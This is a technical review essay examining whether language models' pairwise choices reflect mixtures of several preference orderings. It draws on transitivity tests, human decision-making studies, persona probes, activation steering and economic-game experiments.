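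In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein found that GPT-4o makes the same mistakes when the phrasing or language of a prompt changes, but often answers inconsistently when substantially different prompts require the same information. This looks more like context determining which beliefs a model expresses than like a random draw for each answer. Chawla and colleagues vary only the role and wording of their prompts, so they would miss most differences of this kind.

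For half-lives, three models have a single ordering and the other four have counts from 1.99 to 4.48. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge alternate between several mistaken rankings, while models without any knowledge settle on one uninformative ranking. This is plausible, but a model that knows the half-lives well should also have a single ordering. Gemma 4 31B fits this pattern for cities, where its single ordering correlates strongly with the true populations. The count therefore has to be combined with a measure of accuracy to tell how much a model knows.

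On the moral dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues interpret the components as distinct systems of value, mainly because they can describe some of the components in moral terms. But the statistical pattern is the same as for cities. A model could have one set of values but be uncertain how to apply it to an unusual description, such as a child in a stroller who is crossing illegally. It might then rank that description high in some answers and low in others, and the fit would represent this uncertainty as two orderings. A coherent moral description is some evidence against this explanation, and the human components have one, while Gemma 3 12B's do not.

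### What aggregate rankings conceal

If a model has several orderings, its aggregate ranking can be misleading in comparisons with other models. Suppose one model follows the ordering ABC in 60% of its answers and CBA in 40%, while another follows ABC in 40% and CBA in 60%. Their majority rankings are opposites, although both models have the same two orderings. Two models with the same majority ranking could also give a user very different advice, because a second ordering with less weight can leave that ranking unchanged.

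On the Moral Machine, Chawla and colleagues report that Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar aggregate rankings, although some of their components disagree. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B have dissimilar aggregate rankings, but some of their components agree. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B are similar in both their aggregate rankings and their components, while OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B are largely dissimilar in both.

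Agreement between some components of two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are many pairs to compare. Two models with five components each have 25 pairs. If the orderings were random rankings of 50 items, the highest of 25 independent correlations would average about 0.28. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, the example of hidden agreement, have the most components on this task, so they also have the most pairs that could match by chance. Comparing the correlations with those from shuffled orderings would make them easier to interpret.

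Averaging can also make a model's answers look more orderly than they are. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty. The acts were divided into six groups, from severe to mild, and each pair appeared in both orders. The researchers read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the models' output instead of estimating them from repeated answers. This gave 60 sets of choice probabilities, one for each combination of model, severity and order.

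They then checked whether *any* mixture of orderings could produce each set. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) had earlier proposed the same criterion for language models. It allows any number of orderings with any weights, so a set that fails it is also incompatible with the mixture of Chawla and colleagues, however many components they allow. For any three items, one requirement is

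p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1.

Only 13 of the 60 sets could come from a mixture, while 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests. Their aggregate rankings were almost the same, with violations of physical care ranked worst and violations of loyalty least bad, though no individual set had produced that ranking.

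For example, suppose p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C) are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5 in one set. The left side of the requirement is then 1.5, so the set fails. Averaging it with a set whose rates are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 gives 0.70, 0.70 and 0.55, which lowers the left side to 0.85, so the averaged rates pass. Chawla and colleagues also pool their data over four prompts and both orders before they fit the mixture, so a good fit does not show that the answers to any single prompt come from a mixture.

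Wasson and colleagues' individual sets are a hard test, though, because each uses only one order of presentation, which leaves the full effect of position in place. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the triples that violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. The researchers averaged over order and severity together. Averaging only the two orders within each severity group would have reduced the position bias without mixing different acts. They also had to switch off the models' reasoning to read the probabilities, whereas some of the models in Chawla and colleagues' study reasoned before they answered.

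## Checking whether the fitted orderings are real

Chawla and colleagues fit their mixture using only *win counts*, the number of times a language model picked each item over each of the others. Very different ways of choosing can produce the same win counts, including some that involve no orderings at all.

### What win counts leave out

A chooser that follows the ordering ABC half the time and its reverse, CBA, the other half will pick each option in any pair half the time. So will a chooser that flips a coin for every answer. Researchers can't tell the two apart from separate answers, no matter how many they collect.

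The equivalence also affects the coin flips in the fitted mixture. Suppose a component settles a share α of its choices by coin flip, and that its scores alone would pick A over B with probability s. The reversed scores would do so with probability 1 − s. If the component instead followed its scores with weight 1 − α/2 and the reversed scores with weight α/2, A would win with probability

(1 − α/2) · s + (α/2) · (1 − s) = α/2 + (1 − α) · s,

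which is exactly the rate with coin flips. An ordering with 20% coin flips is therefore indistinguishable from one that settles 90% of choices while its reverse settles 10%. The first description has one component and the second has two. Since the win counts fit both equally well, the choice between them depends on the assumptions built into the fit.

Answers given together contain more information. Suppose researchers ask about all three pairs of A, B and C in one block, and the chooser keeps to one ordering within it. A chooser with just the orderings ABC and CBA will produce only two of the eight possible answer patterns. Coin flips produce all eight, and on average a quarter of the blocks are cyclic. The table shows the expected number of blocks out of 100. Its last two columns come from *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011).

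| Winners of A/B, B/C and A/C | Ordering | ABC or CBA | Coin flips | Three orderings | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A | ABC | 50 | 12.5 | 33 | 0 |
| A, B, C | none (cycle) | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 66 |
| A, C, A | ACB | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, C | CAB | 0 | 12.5 | 33 | 0 |
| B, B, A | BAC | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, B, C | BCA | 0 | 12.5 | 34 | 0 |
| B, C, A | none (cycle) | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 34 |
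| B, C, C | CBA | 50 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |

The chooser with three orderings and the chooser with two cycles both pick A over B, B over C and C over A about two thirds of the time, even though the first is transitive in every block and the second in none.

### The largest cycle a mixture can produce

Win counts can still rule out a mixture. Take the three choices that make up a cycle: A over B, B over C and C over A. An ordering can agree with at most two of them, because agreeing with all three would make it a cycle. The rates of a mixture are weighted averages over its orderings, so

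p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2.

The three rates in a cycle can add up to at most 2, for any number of orderings with any weights, as long as the weights are the same for every pair. If the rates are equal, they can't exceed two thirds, so no such mixture can produce a cycle with every rate at 0.9. One strong preference also limits the other two. GPT-OSS 20B strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If it did so 95% of the time, the other two rates in its cycle could add up to at most 1.05, so at least one of them could be no higher than 0.525.

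Wasson and colleagues checked published model data against this requirement and found that 47 of their 60 sets of choice probabilities could not have come from a mixture. Chawla and colleagues report no such check, although they have the rates for all 19,600 triples in each task. Passing the check would not prove that a mixture fits their 50 items, because Regenwetter and colleagues explain that these inequalities guarantee a fit only when there are at most five items.

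Failing the check would not rule out a single ordering either, if the error rate can differ from pair to pair. The adviser who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% exceeds the limit, with a total of 2.1. But she might always rank the places ABC and make more mistakes on the last pair. Mistakes tied to a particular pair, such as misreading an unusual combination of options, can have this effect, but noise in the scores of items can't, because it only produces a mixture of orderings.

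### Intransitive choices in people

Psychologists had to separate noise from structure in people's preferences long before anyone studied those of language models. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a sensible rule, called a *lexicographic semiorder*, that produces cycles without noise. Suppose an employer chooses the applicant with the higher IQ, but chooses the more experienced one if their scores differ by 3 points or less, because the tests are unreliable. Three applicants have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and those with lower scores have more experience. The employer will prefer the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

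Tversky tested it with five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize. Participants saw the chance only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences would be easy to overlook. He expected some of them to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

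Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. One participant picked gamble *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but *a* over *e* only 15%. Tversky rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight. In an interview afterwards, one participant described almost exactly the expected rule and said he did not think it would lead to intransitive choices.

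Regenwetter and colleagues object that a person with several transitive orderings can also produce majority cycles. They tested instead whether any mixture of orderings could have produced the observed rates. Under any mixture, the three rates around a cycle can add up to at most 2. The participant just described exceeded this limit in six places. For example, the rates for *a* over *c*, *c* over *e* and *e* over *a* added up to 2.15. With only 20 answers per pair, though, excesses of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Only one of the eight participants had rates that differed significantly from what a mixture could produce.

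They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Besides Tversky's gambles, with the prizes adjusted for inflation, they used a set with equal expected values and a set with gift certificates as prizes. Of the 54 resulting sets of rates, 18 fell outside the limits for a mixture, but only two did so significantly, and both came from the same student. The test was reasonably sensitive, since it rejected the mixture 76.6% of the time in simulations with 1,000 randomly chosen sets of rates that no mixture can produce.

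### Separating error from a change of preference

Birnbaum argues that this test has the same weakness as the one it replaced, because it still uses only rates. He constructed an example in which the three rates around a cycle add up to 1.99, just within the limit. But the same cyclic pattern occurs in 71 of 200 blocks, whereas a mixture that drew a new ordering for every answer would produce it in at most about 59 on average. The data almost perfectly fit a different model, in which the chooser's true preferences are cyclic in 66% of blocks and follow the ordering ACB in the rest, with an error rate of about 20% on each pair.

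This explanation uses Birnbaum's *true-and-error model*. It assumes that a person's true preferences, which may be cyclic, stay fixed within a block and can change between blocks. Each pair has its own error rate e, and errors are independent. To estimate e, researchers ask the same question twice in a block. The two answers differ only if exactly one of them is an error, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If 18% of repeated answers differ, e is 10%. The share p of blocks in which the person truly prefers A then follows from how often both answers are A:

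p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e².

The first term covers a true preference for A with no errors, and the second a true preference for B with two errors.

Birnbaum applied the true-and-error model to 327 people who had answered ten questions twice each in Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*. On one of the questions, 78% gave the same answer both times, compared with the 55% expected if the two answers were independent. The model fitted all ten questions, while independence failed on every one. However, stable differences between people are enough to make each person's two answers alike, so these results are weak evidence on whether any one person has several orderings.

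The evidence about individuals is more relevant. When Birnbaum reanalysed data from the 18 students in Regenwetter and colleagues' study, 15 gave more similar answers in repetitions that were closer together, which should not happen if each answer is an independent draw. He also mentions a few participants in another experiment who followed one ordering perfectly through at least two blocks and later followed the opposite ordering just as perfectly, a sequence that independent draws would almost never produce.

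In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defended the original analysis against a later paper in which Birnbaum continued this criticism. They argued that his two new tests of independence have unknown false-alarm rates and give results that do not replicate within the same participant.

The two sides disagree much less about transitivity. Birnbaum also finds little evidence for the intransitivity that Tversky claimed, and he and Gutierrez estimated that only 1% of 327 people had truly cyclic preferences on the triple they analysed. *Risky decision making* (2016) likewise calls the earlier evidence for systematic intransitivity indecisive. But the choice of method can matter for individuals. One of the 18 students repeated the same cycle among four gambles in 12 of 20 repetitions, which has a probability of 0.008 under independence and transitivity. The test based on rates gave p = 0.09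 for the same student. Birnbaum cautions that 0.008 exaggerates the evidence, because there were five ways to pick four gambles out of five.

Researchers can guarantee that a language model's answers are independent, which is disputed for people, by asking each question in a new conversation. The model then has no memory of its earlier answers, and its weights do not change. The test of Regenwetter and colleagues is therefore better justified here than it was with students. But blocks assembled from separate conversations contain no information beyond the rates. To learn whether an ordering persists from one answer to the next, researchers have to give those answers some shared context.

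### Other structures that could fit

Chawla and colleagues take three possible sources of intransitivity from the literature: comparison on several attributes, correlated noise and the aggregation of several orderings. They fit a model only for the third and compare its held-out predictions with those of single-ordering models, so the gains do not show that it would predict better than models of the other two.

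In the Moral Machine dilemmas, the pedestrians differ in age, occupation and whether they are crossing legally, so a model could plausibly be comparing them on several attributes rather than switching between orderings. GPT-OSS 20B might spare the executive over the athlete because of his status, the old woman over the executive because she is frail, and the athlete over the old woman because he has longer to live. It could then make each of these three choices 90% of the time, which no fixed-weight mixture of orderings can produce.

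One way to test for this, suggested by the human experiments, is to change the spacing of the options. When Tversky doubled the steps in the chance of winning, the number of students who showed the cyclic pattern in a short session fell from 13 to 6 out of 36. Larger differences are harder to ignore, so the rule predicts this fall. With language models, researchers could describe people whose ages differ by small or large steps and check whether cycles appear where a threshold on age would produce them.

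The other test changes something the two options share, which a rule that compares options attribute by attribute would ignore. Birnbaum and Gutierrez offered people a choice between a gamble that paid either $4.25 or $3.25 and one that paid either $7.25 or $1.25. When both gambles had a 5% chance of paying the larger prize, 95% of people chose the first. When that chance was 95%, only 7% did. A lexicographic semiorder predicts the same choice in both cases, so this is evidence against people using Tversky's rule. For a language model, researchers could add to both descriptions that the pedestrian is crossing illegally. If that changed the choice, the model could not be comparing the two people only on the attributes that differ.

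Correlated noise is harder to distinguish from a mixture of orderings. Suppose the weight a model gives to youth varies slightly from answer to answer. The scores of all the children then rise and fall together, much as they would if one ordering replaced another. But the weight varies over a continuous range, so the answers don't come from a short list of orderings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from several orderings without modelling the correlations. Majority cycles would help tell the two apart, because normally distributed noise can't produce them even when it is correlated.

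Additional components might also correct the shape of the curve that turns score gaps into choice probabilities. All the single-ordering models in the comparison use a logistic curve, with or without coin flips. If the true curve has another shape, two components that rank the items in the same order but with different score gaps could predict held-out choices better than one, even without a second ordering.

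The table shows what each structure allows when the win counts are exact.

| Structure | Majority cycles | Total around a cycle above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordering, normal noise in the scores, correlated or not | no | no |
| One ordering, with an error rate below one half that varies by pair | no | yes |
| Mixture of orderings with fixed weights | yes | no |
| Attributes that count differently from pair to pair | yes | yes |

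The fits for Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine and OLMo 3 7B on half-lives use a single component, so they don't explain these models' excess contradictions. The fits may have missed additional orderings whose scores were highly correlated. Or the contradictions may have another cause, such as unequal noise or habits tied to particular pairs. If so, the same cause may be present in the other models, where extra components could be absorbing some of its effects.

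Researchers could simulate answers from each fitted mixture and check whether they violate transitivity as much as the real answers do. In a related comparison for Qwen 3.6 35B on the Moral Machine, Chawla and colleagues show that the mixture predicts the observed rates more closely than a single ordering with coin flips does. This doesn't show whether the mixture reproduces the observed violations of transitivity.

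### Where an ordering could be drawn

When a model answers with a single letter and no reasoning, there is no step at which it could randomly select an ordering. For a fixed prompt, the network computes the same letter probabilities every time, such as 0.68 for sacrificing the executive, and the software then samples a letter from those probabilities. This sampling is the only random step, and it comes after the network's computation, so for such answers the mixture of orderings only describes how the probabilities for different pairs are related.

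It could still be a good description. A network trained to predict what many people write should ideally assign each answer the probability that those people would give it. It would then reproduce the population's average rates, including any Condorcet cycle, even though the orderings belong to the people who wrote the text and the network never selects one.

But conflicting values don't always produce a mixture. Suppose one set of values, with weight 0.7, favours sacrificing the executive over the child by 2 points, and another, with weight 0.3, favours sacrificing the child by 1 point. If the network adds the weighted scores before it computes a probability, the gap is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1, and it sacrifices the executive with probability 0.75. Every item then has one combined score, so all choices follow a single ordering, however strongly the two sets of values disagree. The choices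 look like a mixture only if the network averages probabilities instead.

Comparing two models suggests that many components can arise even if a model does not draw orderings. Qwen 2.5 14B answers directly, while DeepSeek-R1 14B reasons first and took roughly 90 times as long over the same questions. DeepSeek built its model from a Qwen model of the same size. Despite the difference in reasoning, the two models' component counts are nearly the same for cities and similar for half-lives. DeepSeek-R1 14B has a much higher count on the Moral Machine, but the fit for Qwen 2.5 14B failed a convergence check there.

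A model that reasons before it answers could select an ordering at random each time it runs, because the software samples each word of the reasoning at random. If an early sentence mentions how many years of life each person has left, the rest of the argument may follow from it. In another run, the model might begin with who is crossing legally. Chawla and colleagues discarded the reasoning text, or *trace*, and used only the final answers, but they suggest checking their components by analysing the topics of such traces.

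### An experiment with shared traces

To find out whether a trace selects an ordering, researchers would need several answers that follow the same trace. They could let the model reason about one dilemma, save the conversation before it answers, and make many copies. Each copy would continue with a different question, which the model has to answer immediately. Using separate copies prevents the model from seeing its earlier answers and trying to stay consistent with them. The new questions should involve different people from the first dilemma, so that remarks about a particular person do not carry over directly.

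The researchers would repeat this with many independently sampled traces. Suppose one ordering is drawn for 70% of traces and another for the remaining 30%, and the model picks a certain option on each of two questions with probability 0.84 under the first ordering and 0.32 under the second. The overall rate is 0.68 on each question. If the trace fixes the ordering, the model will pick that option on both questions after 52% of traces, compared with 47% if the answers are independent. The correlation between the answers is then 0.26, which a test at the 5% level would detect about 80% of the time with 110 traces. Asking each question several times per copy would also give an error rate for every pair, as in the true-and-error model.

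Answers could correlate within traces for a simpler reason. For example, a trace might make the model more likely to pick the first option. The researchers should therefore vary the order and labels of the options independently in every copy. They should also sort the traces into groups using half of the questions and test whether each group follows its own ordering on the other half. If the fitted components are real, each group's ordering should resemble that of a fitted component, and its share of the traces should be about equal to that component's weight.

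The content of the traces would provide a separate check. People who have not seen the answers could label each trace by the value it appeals to, and the researchers could test whether the labels predict the choices. But a trace might only justify a choice the model would have made anyway, so the researchers should also edit some traces, for example by replacing an argument about age with one about status. If the trace selects the ordering, these edits should change the answers to the other questions in the way the corresponding component predicts.

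## Checking the orderings against personas, activations and behaviour

Researchers can check an ordering against evidence other than the choices used to fit it, such as the model's reasoning traces. They can also tell a model which priorities to hold and see whether the fitted ordering matches them, look for the ordering in the network's activations, or test whether it predicts the model's behaviour in other tasks.

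### Recovering planted priorities

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three open-weight models written instructions about what to care about and had them play economic games. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. In each round, the model and a scripted partner each received ten tokens. In one game, they could contribute tokens to a project that benefited both. In another, contributions reduced the risk of a shared loss. In the third, both players drew on a resource that could run out. The players' decisions also helped or harmed an environmental outcome, which was reported separately from earnings. The prompt stated the partner's rule, so the model didn't have to predict the partner's moves.

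The researchers assume that the model values an outcome at

U = m · [(1 − a) · X + a · Y] − q · |X − Y| + e · E.

X is the model's own payoff, Y the partner's and E the environmental outcome. The weights m, q and e apply to money, equality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. A negative q means the model prefers a larger gap between the payoffs. Altruism, a, is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's payoff.

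Each of 24 persona prompts describes one combination of these values without using numbers. For example, one persona cares only about the environment, and another cares about equality and its own payoff. The persona that cares about nothing has no target values, which leaves 23 to compare with the estimates.

Suppose contributing a token costs the model 0.4 tokens and gives the partner 0.8. A persona that cares only about money should contribute if a, the weight it puts on the partner's payoff, is above one third, because the gain of 0.8a then outweighs the loss of 0.4(1 − a). One such decision shows only whether a is above or below one third, so the researchers varied the stakes over 500 scenarios per game.

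A low contribution might also be a mistake. The probability of each action is therefore

P(action) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · P_full + ω · P_now] + ε/11.

P_full applies when the model considers all remaining rounds, and P_now when it considers only the current one. Both make actions with higher utility more likely, without always selecting the best, and both allow for a tendency to repeat the previous action. A share ε of decisions are lapses, in which the model picks one of the 11 possible actions at random, much like the coin flips in Chawla and colleagues' mixture. The fit estimates the priorities and the errors together.

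Across all personas and values, the intended and estimated numbers correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and at 0.83 in a separate battery of 15 choice tests, such as dividing tokens between oneself and someone else. An estimate that recorded only whether each intended number was negative, zero or positive would do about as well, correlating with the intended numbers at 0.88. The table compares some of the intended numbers with the average estimates.

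| Intended value | Estimate from games | Estimate from choice tests |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Equality −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Equality −1/2 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Equality 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Money 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Environment 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The fits identified a persona's priorities much more accurately than the strength of those priorities. In the games, they barely distinguished a weight of one third on money from a weight of one half. Their accuracy also depended on the game. For the persona that cares only about the environment, the estimated weight was 0.99 in the game about a shared loss but 0.42 in the game about a shared resource.

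An estimate can miss its target because the fit is wrong or because the model doesn't follow the instruction as intended. Abels and colleagues have some evidence that the model doesn't follow it as intended. When they fixed the priorities at their intended values and fitted only the errors, they predicted held-out choices less well in all three games than with the estimated priorities. Estimates from one game also correlated with estimates from another about as strongly as the intended values did, and usually more strongly for equality. Random estimation errors would not recur like this, but a flaw in the utility function could, because the researchers used the same function for every game.

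They do not report what share of choices the fit attributes to error, but they show that it needs to allow for some error. A version that always plans ahead and almost always picks the best action predicted held-out choices worse. The share would be hard to interpret anyway, because the fit starts from the assumption that errors are rare, and self-interest and short-sightedness can both explain the same low contribution. The researchers acknowledge that estimating priorities and errors together does not guarantee that the two can be uniquely separated.

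Because they fitted each persona separately, their results show that a fit can roughly recover one set of priorities when the analyst knows which answers belong together. Recovering hidden orderings is harder. To test this, researchers could combine two personas' answers in a 70 to 30 ratio, remove the labels and check whether Chawla and colleagues' mixture model returns two components with those weights. Unlike artificial data, these answers would contain a language model's real slips and position effects.

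### One scale of value for several orderings

The first utility probes predicted a single average ranking from a network's activations. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* examines whether models use the same internal information for different orderings. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to do, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, and fitted utilities for a pool of 6,000 tasks. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from each model's activations without a persona prompt, a condition they call the Assistant. On tasks outside the training set, the probes' predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

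They next applied the Gemma probe, unchanged, to the activations that the same tasks produced under six persona prompts. One of these describes an evil character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. This persona's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.15, which is far from a reversal. If the utilities are normally distributed, two orderings with this correlation disagree on about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated orderings. The probe's scores correlated with the evil persona's utilities at +0.24, whereas a probe that could only reproduce the Assistant's preferences should have correlated negatively with them.

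This is possible because the probe's weights stay fixed while the activations change with the prompt. Suppose the probe reads one number from the activations, and a request for a threatening letter produces −2 under the Assistant and +1 under the evil persona. The same probe would then rate the task as bad for the Assistant and good for the evil persona. Several orderings can share an internal representation of value in this sense. The network doesn't need a separate list for each persona if it can compute how good a task is given the prompt and put the result on a common scale.

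In a more direct test, the researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and wrote the model's responses themselves. The Gemma probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower on average under the Assistant persona, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. A probe trained on a separate network that only encodes the text did not show this reversal, so the words of the conversation alone probably don't explain it. But the reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations at the end of the response. In Qwen, and at the end of the request in both models, the gap narrowed under the evil persona, but the harmful versions still scored lower.

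The sharing is also partial. With a correlation of 0.24, the probe would put about 58% of the evil persona's pairs in the right order. Across all combinations of seven personas, including the Assistant, the average correlation was about 0.44. The probes remained biased towards the preferences they were trained on. Among the six prompted personas, a probe's predictions for a new persona had a correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's utilities but only 0.43 with the new persona's own. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation for new personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

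The researchers looked for a single ordering underlying all the personas and found no clear sign of one. After they accounted for the preferences of the training persona and the new one, the predictions leaned no more towards the Assistant's preferences than towards those of several other personas.

A shared scale of value makes it harder to say how many orderings a model has. The prompt "you adore cheese" raised both the probe's scores for tasks about cheese and the model's tendency to choose them. Across many such prompts, the two shifts correlated at about 0.95. Changing one sentence of a ten-sentence biography from fascination with a subject to boredom let the Gemma probe identify the matching task among 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons. If small changes to the prompt can change the values this precisely, there may be as many orderings as there are prompts. A mixture with a handful of components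 would then summarise the prompts the researchers happened to use.

### What steering adds

To test whether Gemma uses the information that the probe reads, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those for the other. At a strength of 6% of the activations' average size, Gemma chose the favoured task about 99% of the time. With the signs reversed, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The probe trained on the Assistant also steered all six prompted personas, moving the average share of choices for the favoured task from about 5% to about 95%. These results are causal evidence that the model uses the information, which was missing for the first utility probes.

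When the model wrote freely, the effect of the same push also depended on the persona. Under the evil persona, the push raised language-model ratings of how evil the text was from 3.1 to 4.9. Under the Assistant, the ratings stayed at the bottom of the scale, although the push changed how willing the model was to help. So the direction seems to strengthen whatever the active persona favours, and it doesn't stand for evil or any other fixed content.

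Two further results limit what steering establishes. First, removing the direction from Gemma's activations left the model's majority choice unchanged on 98% to 99% of pairs. The direction can push choices, but the model does not depend on it, presumably because other directions carry similar information. Second, a good probe does not guarantee that its direction controls choices. The Qwen probe predicted utilities better than the Gemma probe, but steering with it failed. In a pilot with ten pairs, pushes of about the same relative strength shifted Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, and much stronger pushes shifted them by at most 17 points.

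### Does a persona only follow instructions?

A sceptic can object that persona experiments show only that models follow instructions. A model that avoids constructive tasks after a prompt describes them as disgusting need not have a second ordering. The probe's direction might likewise track compliance with the prompt instead of value.

Steering is evidence against reading the direction as compliance. When the researchers applied a positive push to the words of a harmless task, the evil persona chose that task, against its instructions. If the direction meant compliance, the push should have moved the persona towards harmful tasks wherever it was applied. The researchers also used prompts that leave the decision open, such as one that expresses love for maths and boredom with cheese, followed by a maths problem about cheese. With these prompts, the shifts in the probe's scores correlated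 at 0.88 with the shifts in the model's choices. They also tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to have a certain character without a persona prompt. A probe from the original model predicted the preferences of all 11 versions better than the original model's own utilities did.

These results concern what the direction represents and do not show that the evil ordering is the model's own in any deeper sense. A different reply is that the default Assistant is also a persona. A network trained on text can continue it in many voices, and developers then train it to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. The model's ordinary preferences therefore also come from learning to play a part, and it is unclear why they should count as real if a prompted character's do not. Adding the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" hardly changed Gemma's utilities, which correlated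 at 0.975 with those measured without a prompt. This supports the reply only weakly, because a redundant instruction would change little even if the Assistant were not a persona.

A character built in by training may still differ from one that a prompt adds for a single conversation. The researchers trained a sadistic version of Qwen and applied the Assistant's probe to it. The probe's predictions had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and a probe trained on the sadist had a correlation of only 0.05 with the Assistant's utilities. The training may have created a largely separate representation of value. But the successful transfer between prompted personas was in Gemma, so the difference could also be due to the model.

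Persona experiments are evidence about context-bound orderings even if the model is only obeying the prompt, because a persona prompt is an observable context that changes the ordering. However, the prompt describes the ordering that the model then expresses. The experiments therefore show that one network can express several orderings, which partly share a representation, but not that the ordering will change in a context that mentions no preferences, such as writing a news article.

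The models in Abels and colleagues' games departed from their instructions, which partly answers the objection. A model that merely obeyed an instruction to care only about the environment would not give it a weight of 0.42. The experiments also included a condition with no persona, which is more informative about ordinary contexts.

### From choice tests to games

Without a persona, the three models appeared to have different priorities in the choice tests and in the games. In the tests, they gave about equal weight to their own money and the other person's, but in every game their estimated altruism was close to zero. They put a high weight on the environment in the tests and a substantially lower one in the games. They gave equality little weight in both.

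Planning errors can't explain all of this. Abels and colleagues used the fits from the choice tests to predict decisions in the final round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In all three games, all three models earned more for themselves than the fits predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse Glimmer and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of the money while the fits predicted a more equal split.

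This is what context-bound orderings would look like, with one set of priorities for questions about dividing tokens and another for games with a partner. With the persona prompts, the priorities also carried over between games better than from the tests to the games, at least for money and the environment. But the researchers described each game in only one way, so the difference might come from the wording of the instructions. The utility function may also omit something that matters in games, such as a wish to reward a cooperative partner. A model with one stable ordering that included such a wish could then appear to change its priorities.

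### From general principles to particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' *stated preferences*, the principles they endorse in general, with their *revealed preferences*, the principles that seem to guide their decisions in specific situations. The researchers wrote 23 general questions and asked each in ten paraphrases to estimate how often a model favours a principle. They then described concrete situations and counted how often the model chose the option that fits the same principle. The *deviation* is the absolute difference between the two rates.

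The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both of which their developers have since replaced. GPT-4.1's average ranged from 0.20 for questions about fairness to 0.62 for those about reciprocity. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model infers from each situation which principle should apply, so a small change in the situation can lead it to apply a different one.

Some of the deviation has simpler causes. If a model gave each answer half the time in both settings, and the researchers collected ten answers in each, chance alone would produce an average deviation of about 0.18. The paired questions also don't always test the same preference. One general question asks whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching situation, the model plays Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, and chooses between two women. A model could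 believe that most people care more about money and still have Peter choose the more attractive woman, without contradicting itself. Another pair asks whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether a car should swerve and hit two people instead of five. A single ordering could support different answers to these questions because the numbers have changed.

Other examples are harder to dismiss. In one, a model says whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations, then fills in a pronoun for a nurse and for an engineer. If it endorses the principle but picks "she" for the nurse and "he" for the engineer, it isn't applying its stated rule. But a mismatch between a principle and habitual word choice is weak evidence for a second ordering. Gu and colleagues compare only two principles at a time, so they can't show that the choices in any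 situation follow a consistent ranking specific to that situation.

### Preferred rewards and the quality of work

All these comparisons still involve choosing between options. Zhou and Ackerman set up a writing competition to test whether a model's ranking affects how well the model works. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the outcome the sponsor would fund, which came from the top third of the model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other.

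A panel of three language models judged 8,400 pairs of texts without knowing which reward went with which text. The models saw each pair in both orders, and a majority vote decided the winner. The text that went with the preferred reward won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so any average effect is probably small. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred reward, and its estimated win rate for translations was slightly below 50%.

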